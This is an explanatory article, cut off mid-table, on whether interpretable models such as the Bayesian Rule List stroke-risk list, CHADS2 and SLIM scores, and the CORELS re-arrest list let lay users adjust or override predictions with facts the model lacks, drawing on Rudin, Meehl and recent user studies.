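# Whether interpretable models let lay users combine their own knowledge with predictions

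## What it means to combine one's own knowledge with a prediction

Interpretable machine learning deals with predictive models simple enough for a person to read. Researchers have built such models for medicine, criminal justice and finance. People who receive a prediction often have relevant knowledge that the model lacks, and proponents argue that a readable model lets them see what the prediction leaves out and correct for it. Critics reply that seeing how a model works is little help to someone who does not already understand the subject. Many of the relevant experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and researchers added more in 2025 and 2026.

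*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) gives a short list of rules for estimating the one-year stroke risk of patients recently diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. If the patient has had paralysis of one side of the body and is over 60, the risk is 58.9%. Otherwise, if his record contains a cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke, it is 47.8%. Otherwise, if he has had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke", it is 23.8%. Four further rules cover everyone else. Suppose a patient has had a mini-stroke but matches neither of the first two rules, so his estimated risk is 23.8%. A relative who lives with him knows that he isn't taking the blood-thinning tablets his doctor prescribed to prevent clots, but this isn't in his record. She has to combine that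 fact with the 23.8% estimate to judge his risk.

### Models, features and explanations

A predictive model turns facts about a case into a prediction. Each kind of fact it can use is called a feature. An algorithm builds the model from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Letham and colleagues took their training data from the insurance claims of 12,586 people with atrial fibrillation on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The candidate features were age, gender and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and conditions. An algorithm that favours short lists selected the few features that appear in the seven lines.

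The model could not use the relative's fact, because an insurance claim can show that a pharmacy supplied tablets but not that anyone took them. Drugs were among the candidate features, but none are in the final list, so even a recorded prescription does not affect the 23.8%. Both the relative's fact and the prescription are outside information, meaning facts about the case that the user has and the model did not use.

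A rule list of this sort is an interpretable model because its calculation is simple enough to read. Anyone can see where the 23.8% came from by reading down the list. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review of methods for that field, gives short rule lists as a standard example, along with linear regression with few terms. Scoring systems, which add up a few small whole-number points and convert the total into a risk, are also interpretable. Most well-known AI systems are too complex to read this way. For example, a network that classifies photographs of skin contains millions of numbers, and nobody can follow its calculation. Its developers can instead offer a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate account of what the model has done. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds: a heat map of the parts of the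 image that counted most, a set of similar pictures with the same diagnosis, and a few sentences from a language model.

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. A model that predicts re-arrest may use only age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to explain it could reproduce its predictions fairly well but attribute them to race, which the original model never used. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also distinguishes post-hoc methods, which give approximations, from interpretable models, which their makers keep simple enough for people to inspect directly.

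Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, complain that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that even readable models need explanations, because the reasons a person takes straight from a decision tree or a rule list can contain a great many unnecessary conditions. For instance, a 55-year-old patient with no paralysis fails two conditions of the first rule in the stroke list, although failing either one would have been enough. A careful reader can sort this out unaided in a list of seven lines, but it would be much harder with seventy.

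### Adjusting, overriding and building in

The relative might adjust the prediction, using 23.8% as a starting point. To do this well, she needs to know whether to raise or lower it and by how much. Rudin worries about the second part, because she holds that with an unreadable model it is very difficult to "manually calibrate" how much an extra fact should change the risk. In a set of slides, Rudin (2021) says that doctors can calibrate the score from 2HELPS2B, a scoring system for seizure risk, with information that is not in the database, and lists this as an advantage of the system.

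She might instead override the prediction, ignoring the number altogether. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes end users as deciding when to trust a prediction, when to override it and how to fit it into their work. Overriding is easier than adjusting because she only has to judge that the prediction is unreliable in this case, not by how much. But it discards more information, since if she ignores the figure because of the tablets, she also loses what she could have learned from the list about the mini-stroke.

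Many experiments let participants accept or override a prediction but not adjust it. For example, if the model and the participant must each label a mole cancerous or harmless, the participant can only agree or disagree with the model. Results from such a task are weak evidence on whether people can adjust a predicted probability, such as 23.8%, to make it more accurate.

Knowledge can also go into the model before it makes any prediction. Rudin mentions models whose output can only rise as a certain feature rises, and models that favour the variables that subject experts consider important. In her own example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data improved it significantly, partly because the team found faults in the dataset and false assumptions about where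 the data came from. Building the relative's knowledge into the stroke list would require finding out whether thousands of past patients took their tablets and then rebuilding the list. The relative cannot do that, and it would change the predictions for everyone who takes or skips the tablets, when she is concerned with one man. Lay users can therefore normally only adjust or override a prediction.

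### Knowing the task, the model and the errors

The dispute centres on what a person must understand to do either of these well. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers in which researchers tested people's understanding with machine-learning models and explanations. They found that every quantitative measure concerned at least one of three things: how the task is solved, how the model reaches its predictions, or where the model errs.

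Task knowledge is knowledge of how the facts of a case bear on the true answer, whatever the model predicts. Researchers usually test it by counting how many final answers people get right. They test understanding of the model by asking people to work out its prediction before seeing it (simulation), or to say how the prediction would change if a fact of the case changed. For model error, they check whether people follow the model when it is right and reject its prediction when it is wrong.

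A person can have any of these without the others. A nurse on a stroke ward knows which conditions and habits cause strokes, and could probably rank ten patients by risk fairly well. If she has never seen the list, she cannot say that it would put this patient at 23.8%, or which patients it gets wrong. A twelve-year-old with the list and the patient's medical record can check each line in order, find that "transient ischaemic attack" in the third line matches the record, and read off 23.8%, without knowing what the words mean or whether the number is accurate. A clerk who keeps a clinic's follow-up records, but has never read the rules and knows no medicine, can notice that patients from one care home have many more strokes than the list predicted, and so know that its predictions for them are too low.

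The clerk's case shows that error is harder to define when the prediction is a percentage. A model that says whether a mole is cancerous can be wrong about a single mole, but one man's outcome cannot show that a stroke risk of 23.8% was wrong, because the figure allows for him having a stroke or not. The list makes an error that a user can act on when a recognisable group of the patients it puts at 23.8% has strokes much more or less often than that.

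These kinds of knowledge are connected, since anyone who knew the true answer to a yes-or-no question and saw the model's prediction would know whether the prediction was wrong. The fact about the tablets is different from all of them because it concerns one patient rather than anything general. To use it, the relative has to know that missing the tablets makes a stroke more likely, which is task knowledge, and that the 23.8% does not already take his tablets into account, which is knowledge of the model.

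### Lay users and two kinds of expert

The relative is a lay user because she has no training in machine learning or in the subject of the prediction. The patient's doctor is an expert in the subject, and the people who built the list are experts in machine learning. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to calling everyone outside the development team an "end user", since doctors and patients may both use a diagnostic tool but need quite different things from it. They also object to ranking people on a single scale from novice to expert. They instead sort knowledge by type (formal learning, practical skill with tools, personal experience) and by what it is about (machine learning, the subject, or the surroundings in which people use the model). By this scheme, the relative has no formal knowledge of strokes, but she has personal knowledge of this patient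 that his doctor and the modellers lack.

Expertise in a subject does not bring expertise in models. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who easily read performance figures but lack the background to make operational decisions, and clinicians and energy traders who have that background but read the figures less easily. In the user evaluation of *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for examining AI explanations, participants who already knew explanation methods could relate the rules that the tool extracted to its scores for each feature. An expert in meteorological data found the link less intuitive, which fits the pattern Paterakis and colleagues describe but is only one person's experience.

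Results for one group can therefore fail for another, and the clearest recent example is the skin-disease research of Xu and colleagues. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles with the help of a model that was right on ten of twelve images. With explanations written by a language model, lay accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the prediction was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the prediction and its confidence level, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Wrong predictions barely reduced accuracy among 153 primary care physicians, whatever the explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the lead author's interpretation that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form their opinion.

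The physicians had a much harder task, which complicates the contrast. They had to name a disease with no options to choose from, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Because the two tasks are difficult to compare, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did. That supports the idea that training matters, but the comparison leaves out people with no medical training.

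Studies of "non-experts" do not always involve lay users. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies. AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine of them, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. However, every participant had to be a health professional with relevant clinical knowledge, so a "non-expert" may be a junior doctor, and the counts do not directly apply to lay users such as a patient's relative.

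Explanations sometimes help non-experts almost as much as experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) describes a manufacturing task in which adding explanations to the model's predictions improved accuracy by 7.7 points for experts and 6.3 points for non-experts recruited online. This may be because most people can recognise a product defect once a machine has pointed to it, whereas few could recognise a stroke risk that way.

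A person also knows more about some things than others. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were unfamiliar with the claims 58% of the time and knew them fully 2.5% of the time. They relied more on their own knowledge when they knew something about the claim. But familiarity had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with the AI system, so using one's own knowledge and departing from the prediction are separate things to measure.

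### The claim and the objection

Rudin, with a judge in mind, claims that someone who can read a model can see which facts went into a prediction, and can therefore judge how much a further fact should raise or lower it. If this extends to lay users, the patient's relative, seeing that the model has no rule about tablets, could sensibly adjust the 23.8% prediction.

Chen and colleagues raise the general objection that an explanation drawn from a model can, by itself, improve people's understanding only of that model. They argue that people must already have some knowledge of the task to understand the task or the model's errors any better. A relative who does not know how much the tablets matter could read the whole list and still have no reason to prefer one new figure to another.

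## How rule lists and scoring systems are built and what they show the reader

The stroke list came from Bayesian Rule Lists, an algorithm that Letham and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The algorithm took every condition, its position and its percentage from the insurance claims, although the finished list looks like something a doctor might have written from experience. The way the algorithm chose them affects what a reader can conclude from the list, particularly about facts missing from it.

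### Bayesian Rule Lists

The algorithm first collects candidate conditions. A candidate is a single fact, such as a past mini-stroke, or a combination, such as paralysis of one side together with age over 60. A standard data-mining program finds the candidates. Letham and colleagues had it keep every condition that applied to at least 10% of patients and contained at most two facts, which left between 2,162 and 2,240 candidates. A rarer condition could not enter the list, however dangerous it was. The absence of a disease, such as "no diabetes", could not enter either, because the program looked only for diseases that appear in the record.

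Next, the algorithm gives every possible list a prior probability, which is its probability before anyone looks at who had a stroke:

$$p(d) = p(m)\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(c_j)\,p(a_j)$$

Here $d$ is the list and $m$ is its number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise" line. Rule $j$ has condition $a_j$, which contains $c_j$ facts. The first factor, $p(m)$, is proportional to $\lambda^m/m!$, where $\lambda$ is roughly the number of rules the researchers expect to need. The factor $p(c_j)$ is proportional to $\eta^{c_j}/c_j!$, where $\eta$ is roughly the number of facts they expect in a condition. The last factor, $p(a_j)$, is the same for every unused candidate with $c_j$ facts. Letham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\eta$ to 1. A length of three rules is then about 4.4 times as probable as a length of six, and a condition with one fact is twice as probable as a condition with two.

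The algorithm then checks how well a list fits the outcomes. It sends each patient down the list to the first line whose condition he meets. At each line it counts the patients who had a stroke, $s_j$, and those who did not, $f_j$, with $j=0$ for the "otherwise" line. The likelihood, or the probability of the recorded outcomes $y$ given the patients' facts $x$ and the list, is

$$p(y \mid x, d) = \prod_{j=0}^{m} \frac{s_j!\,f_j!}{(s_j+f_j+1)!}$$

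Statisticians call this a Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood. "Multinomial" means that all patients at a line share the same chance of each outcome, and "Dirichlet" refers to the range of values that unknown chance might take. The formula is for two outcomes and uses the researchers' assumption that every risk from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely.

Suppose five of ten patients had strokes. With no rules, all ten share one line of the list, and the likelihood is 1/2,772. A rule that separates the five who had strokes from the five who did not raises the likelihood to 1/36. A useless rule, which splits the patients into a group of four with two strokes and a group of six with three, lowers it from 1/2,772 to 1/4,200. Rules that do not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones therefore lower a list's likelihood, even before the prior penalizes them.

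Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a number proportional to the posterior probability, which is how probable the list is given the data. The algorithm cannot calculate this for every list, because 2,000 candidates allow more than 10<sup>19</sup> ordered lists of six rules, so it starts with a random list and repeatedly tries moving, adding or removing a rule at random. It usually keeps a change that makes the list more probable, and sometimes keeps one that makes it less probable, so that it doesn't get stuck. In the long run, it visits each list roughly in proportion to the list's posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran this process from three different starting lists, usually for 50,000 steps, and discarded the first half of each run.

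This produces thousands of lists, and the user needs one. The most probable list tends to be too short, because there are far more long lists than short ones, so each long list gets a smaller share of the prior probability. The researchers therefore calculated the average length and the average number of facts per condition among the sampled lists, then chose the most probable list that roughly matched both averages.

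### The stroke study

Of the drugs and conditions in the records, the algorithm used only those recorded before the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. It split age at 50, 60, 70 and 80. Letham and colleagues divided the 12,586 patients into five parts and built five lists, each from four of the parts, leaving out a different part each time to test the list. One of the five lists reads as follows.

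| Line | Condition | One-year stroke risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| 4 | Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| 5 | Otherwise, altered consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
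| 6 | Otherwise, age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| 7 | Otherwise | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The risk on each line is $(s_j+1)/(s_j+f_j+2)$, which is almost exactly the share of patients at that line who had a stroke. If 83 of 351 patients at the third line had strokes, the formula would give 84/353, or 23.8%, with an interval very close to the one in the table. So the figure for the man with the mini-stroke is probably based on about 350 patients.

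The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had a stroke than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The single lists averaged 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS<sub>2</sub>, a scoring system doctors already used for these patients. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are too complex to read, reached 0.774. The comparison with CHADS<sub>2</sub> favours the list somewhat, because the algorithm learned from the same Medicaid claims that supplied the test patients, while the points in CHADS<sub>2</sub> were already fixed. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. Halving every risk in the table would leave it unchanged, so an AUC of 0.756 is not evidence that 23.8% is the right figure to start from.

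The algorithm can also average the predictions of all the sampled lists instead of choosing one. This raised the AUC to 0.775, matching random forests, but nobody can read an average of thousands of lists. Letham and colleagues suggest showing users a few of the lists as example explanations. Those lists would be post-hoc explanations, and their weakness is that none of them is the model that made the prediction.

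### Scoring systems

CHADS<sub>2</sub> estimates stroke risk by adding up points. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the table that converts the total into a risk.

| Total points | Stroke risk |
|---|---|
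| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

Suppose the man with the mini-stroke is 68 and also has high blood pressure. He gets 2 points for the mini-stroke and 1 for high blood pressure, so his risk is 5.9%, about a quarter of the 23.8% from the rule list. One likely reason is that the CHADS<sub>2</sub> risks come from 1,733 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, while the list comes from people on Medicaid, 14% of whom had a stroke within the year. Another is that different kinds of patients can score three points. A 76-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes who has never had a stroke also gets 5.9%. Both models are easy to read, but a relative who wanted to adjust for the missed tablets would start from 5.9% with one and 23.8% with the other.

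A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS<sub>2</sub>. Developers of other medical scores fitted a statistical model and rounded its coefficients to whole numbers, which can make the risks less accurate. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, describe a method called SLIM that searches for good whole-number points directly. It looks for the points that make this sum as small as possible:

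$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i t_i \le 0] + C\,k + \epsilon\sum_{j}|w_j|$$

There are $N$ past cases. For case $i$, $y_i$ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not, and $t_i$ is the total score, which is a fixed starting number plus the points $w_j$ for each feature $j$ that applies. SLIM predicts "yes" when the total is above zero and "no" when it is below. The bracket counts as 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the first term is the share of errors. In the second term, $k$ is the number of features that have any points and $C$ is the penalty for each. If $C$ is 0.01, SLIM will accept a loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy to remove a feature. The last term is too small to affect accuracy and only ensures that SLIM picks, for example, points of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both make the same predictions. The developers also restrict the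 points to a range such as −10 to 10.

SLIM gives only a yes or a no. Its successor, RiskSLIM, gives a risk, which is what someone needs in order to adjust a prediction. RiskSLIM keeps the whole-number points and the price per feature, but replaces the share of errors with

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i t_i}\right)$$

This term is large when the score gives a high probability to the wrong outcome and close to zero when it gives a high probability to the right one. A total of $t$ means a risk of $1/(1+e^{-t})$, so −2 means 12%, −1 means 27% and 0 means 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting total.

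Developers can build requirements into either method, such as a limit on the number of features or a rule that one feature appears only if another does. They can also make SLIM less likely to use features with many missing values. If 200 of 1,000 patients have no blood-pressure reading, the developers fill in the missing values with estimates and raise the penalty for using that feature by 200/1,000. SLIM then includes blood pressure only if it improves accuracy by 20 percentage points more than a fully recorded feature would have to.

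Researchers have continued to make scores shorter and easier to fit to a purpose. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, built scores for yes-or-no outcomes with 60% fewer rules on average than AutoScore, an established tool, and with competitive accuracy. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) presents a method that chooses whole-number points according to how useful the resulting decisions would be at given risk thresholds. It also lets developers rule out negative points for a feature they know raises the risk. In clinical research, *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* presents a seven-item score for death within 90 days of receiving a heart pump, with estimated risks from 3.6% to 75%. However, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points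 out that whole-number points alone do not make a score practical to use.

### A three-rule list for re-arrest

Bayesian Rule Lists finds a good list but cannot prove that no better one exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS that can. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

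1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

CORELS minimises a score, which is the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm builds lists from the top down. The first rule a person matches settles their prediction, so later rules cannot correct earlier mistakes. Any longer version of a partial list must therefore score at least as high as the partial list's errors and penalties combined. If that total already equals or exceeds the score of the best complete list found, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that begins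 with it. By the end, it has examined or ruled out every possible list.

The resulting lists were right about 66.5% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for the same purpose, was right 66.0% of the time using more than 130 facts about each person. A central point in Rudin's case for readable models is that the lists reach similar accuracy with far fewer facts. Both the lists and COMPAS are still wrong for about a third of the people they assess.

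The list gives no risk estimates, so it is less useful for adjusting a prediction than for checking one. A 24-year-old with three prior offences and a 60-year-old with none both reach the last line, and a reader cannot tell how close either came to the opposite prediction. Angelino and colleagues also warn that the lists are not causal, so the first rule is not evidence that being 19 makes anyone offend.

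### Sets of equally accurate models

Many rule lists usually do about equally well on the same data, so an algorithm that returns only one can give the impression that the data support no other. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose combined penalty for errors and size is within a chosen margin of the lowest. With a margin of 5% and a lowest penalty of 0.30, for example, the set includes every model with a penalty of up to 0.315.

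These sets can be large. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) counted near-optimal models of two kinds for 21 datasets. In falling rule lists, the risk can only go down from one line to the next. Falling trees apply a similar restriction to models that can branch. For the Florida re-arrest data, they found about 155 lists and 1,250 trees on average, although the number of trees varied widely with the portion of the data they used. For several other datasets, they found only one tree. On the re-arrest data, the lists, which are simpler, were wrong slightly more often than the trees (34.9% against 33.1%).

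*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that very sparse models usually perform about as well as complicated ones when data come in tables and outcomes are noisy. It connects this to the Rashomon effect. If very many models are nearly as good as the best, it is not surprising that some of them are short.

Experts can also use what they know by looking through a set of good models for one that relies on the features they trust, instead of having to specify everything in advance. Finding that set is difficult because even 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible decision trees four levels deep. Heile and colleagues' PRAXIS algorithm recovers almost all of the near-optimal trees in a small fraction of the time and memory that earlier methods needed. Methods that enumerate every good rule list still scale poorly as the number of candidate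 rules grows, according to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026).

Two scoring systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can treat the same applicant differently. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) searches near-optimal scoring systems, including some for credit default, for the one that most favours one protected group over another. A lay user normally receives a single model and cannot know what the alternatives would have predicted.

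### Reading the finished model

The stroke list shows every fact that affects a prediction, the order in which the rules apply and the risk on each line. A scoring system shows the features, their points and the risk for each total. The patient's relative can therefore be certain that the calculation doesn't include whether the patient takes his tablets.

Each rule applies only to people who did not match an earlier one. Letham and colleagues give an example based on the passengers of the Titanic. Their list gives a survival chance of 21% for adult men, then 44% for third class, 96% for first class, and 88% for everyone else. The 96% applies only to women and children in first class, not to first class as a whole, because the first rule already covers the men. Similarly, the 23.8% stroke risk for people who have had a mini-stroke does not apply to those who also have a cerebrovascular disorder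 in their record. They are covered by the second line, at 47.8%.

A later line in a rule list can also have a higher risk than an earlier one. In the stroke list, the fifth line has a slightly higher risk than the fourth, and the last has almost twice the risk of the one before it. Falling rule lists avoid this confusion by ordering their rules from highest risk to lowest, but each rule still applies only to people who matched none of the earlier ones.

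The risk on a line is also an average over everyone the line covers. The third line includes people aged 50 and 85, and people who do and don't take their tablets. The interval of 19.5–28.4% expresses uncertainty about their average risk, though readers may mistake it for the range of risks among these patients. It would shrink with more data even if the patients differed enormously from one another. The list doesn't show how many of them take their tablets. If most do, 23.8% is close to the risk of someone who does, but if few do, it is closer to the risk of someone like the relative's patient.

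A fact that does not appear in the model is the hardest to interpret. It may not have been recorded, as with the tablets, it may have been too rare to become a candidate, or the algorithm may have selected other features instead. High blood pressure and diabetes each earn a point in CHADS<sub>2</sub>, but neither is in the seven-line list, although the algorithm could consider every recorded condition. Both may still be relevant to strokes but add little once the list has taken earlier strokes and age into account, or they may appear in another list that is just as accurate. The lists from the five parts of the stroke data overlapped a good deal but were not identical.

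Sometimes people deliberately remove a feature from a score. CHA<sub>2</sub>DS<sub>2</sub>-VASc, a longer version of CHADS<sub>2</sub>, counts female sex as a risk factor, and the 2023 US guidelines recommend this score. *Venous thromboembolisms and stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation* reports that the 2024 European guidelines prefer a version without sex. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* explains that the European change rests on expert consensus and was made partly out of concern that including sex complicates decisions. It maintains that women with atrial fibrillation still face a higher risk than men. A reader who saw only the European score could easily conclude that sex makes no difference.

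## The argument that a readable model lets users add what they know

Rudin makes the argument in a single paragraph of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. It concerns high-stakes decisions, in which a judge or a doctor often has to combine a risk estimate with facts from outside the database. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Some facts that matter to a case are outside the database.
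2. The person using the prediction knows some of them.
3. A readable model shows whether the prediction already takes a fact into account.
4. A readable model also lets the user judge how far the fact should raise or lower the risk.
5. Decisions therefore improve.

The first two premises are easy to accept. A criminal charge is a broad category, and a judge may know that the crime was much worse than the category suggests, just as the stroke patient's relative knows about the tablets. The third and fourth premises are easily confused, but they are separate claims. A user can learn from reading a model that it leaves something out, but not how much to adjust the prediction to account for it.

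### COMPAS and the current crime

Rudin's example is COMPAS, which scores each defendant's risk of re-arrest from 1 (lowest) to 10. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the score ignores the current charges. In the Florida records they found a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences and a score of 1. Judges are supposed to combine the seriousness of the crime with the score themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes that COMPAS has counted the kidnapping won't adjust for it, but one who could read the model would see that it leaves out the current charge.

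This supports the third premise, but the judge wouldn't need a readable model to find the omission. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, has published the form of its violence score without the weights:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{score} = {} & -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{history of violence})\\ & + w_4(\text{vocation and education}) + w_5(\text{history of noncompliance})\end{aligned}$$

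The COMPAS example is mainly an argument against secrecy. Nobody outside Northpointe knows the model's weights, but anyone can see that the current charge is not among its inputs. Rudin concedes in an appendix that people can know which facts even a very complicated model uses, as long as it isn't secret. She also says that COMPAS would be simple enough to read if Northpointe released it.

Readable rules tell a user more than a list of inputs does when the model leaves out a fact that was available to it, as with the drugs in the stroke data. A relative who saw only the list of inputs might conclude that the 23.8% already accounted for a prescription of blood-thinning tablets. She would have to read the finished rules to learn that it doesn't.

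The fourth premise is harder to defend. If Northpointe published every weight in COMPAS, a judge would see one for age and one for history of violence but none for kidnapping, because the current charge isn't an input. To adjust the score correctly, the judge would have to know how much more often people charged with kidnapping are re-arrested than people of the same age and record who face lesser charges, and that can't be worked out from the model. The charge might even make no difference, in which case a score of 1 would be accurate. The judge could still have a good reason to keep the man in custody, since another kidnapping would do more harm than another theft, but that greater harm doesn't make re-arrest more likely.

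Published weights would at least help the judge decide how much to adjust the score. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS and estimated that the raw number behind the general score falls by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33. A judge who considered a kidnapping charge as informative as being ten years younger could then add 0.56 to that number. The judge needs the weight to make this conversion, but the comparison itself comes from what the judge knows about offenders, and the weights do not confirm it.

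The fourth premise does hold when the user knows that a recorded fact is wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who lost his chance of parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. With a readable model, he could have recalculated his score. Similarly, if the stroke patient is over 60 and his record wrongly omits paralysis on one side, his relative can go back to the first line of the list and replace 23.8% with 58.9% without knowing anything about strokes. Such errors are probably common. If 1% of the answers on forms are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake. The missed tablets and the kidnapping cannot be handled this way because neither model has an entry to correct.

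### Broken legs

Psychologists were arguing about when people should overrule formulas long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or formulas are better at combining facts about a person into a prediction. The formula did at least as well in all of the about 20 studies available at the time. Meehl's preface to the 1996 edition, which appears in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counts 136 studies, of which at most 5% favoured the clinician. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole decisions in Pennsylvania, the kind of decision for which courts now use COMPAS.

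Meehl nevertheless described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not have included any, so the formula does not account for them.

The case shows that one outside fact can matter more than everything in a model, but it is unusually easy. A broken leg almost settles the question, so the user can override the prediction without working out how far to move it. Everyone knows that a broken leg usually keeps people from going out. Users also don't have to study the formula's weights, because they obviously don't cover an accident that has only just happened. The relative's problem is harder because missing the tablets makes a stroke more likely but far from certain. She needs to know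 how much more likely, and few lay users do.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that people see too many exceptions, or "broken legs". They accepted that a clinician who spots a real one can beat the formula, but clinicians who were free to override it apparently found so many that they spoiled more predictions than they corrected. The three thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding the formula less often, but nobody had adequately studied this.

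Overriding a model's predictions can add errors even when the model is fairly inaccurate. The three-rule list for re-arrest is right about two-thirds of the time. If a judge reversed 30 of its predictions at random, the judge would introduce about 20 errors and correct about 10, for a net increase of about ten. Reversing predictions helps only if the list is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge picks.

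A readable model could make this problem better or worse. A judge who sees that the list already counts earlier offences has no reason to count them again. But the list leaves out almost everything else a judge might know about a defendant, such as work, family and drug use, and any of these facts can look like a broken leg. COMPAS includes questions about work and drug use and is no more accurate than the list, so in these data such facts seem to add little, at least as COMPAS uses them. A judge who adjusted for employment because the list ignores it would probably be treating an ordinary fact as a broken leg.

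### The cost in accuracy

The argument also assumes that a readable model predicts about as well as an unreadable one. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data have meaningful features, such as ages and diagnoses, and developers have prepared the data properly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One of the prizes went to a readable model, which made each prediction by adding up a separate contribution from each feature. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the black-box and readable approaches. She also criticises a well-known chart of the supposed trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, because it has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

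Some recent work agrees with her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off for data in tables and recommend additive models in particular. However, the competition has become stronger since Rudin wrote. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared many methods on four collections of datasets. These are the average accuracies of four of them:

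| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost, a combination of many decision trees | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
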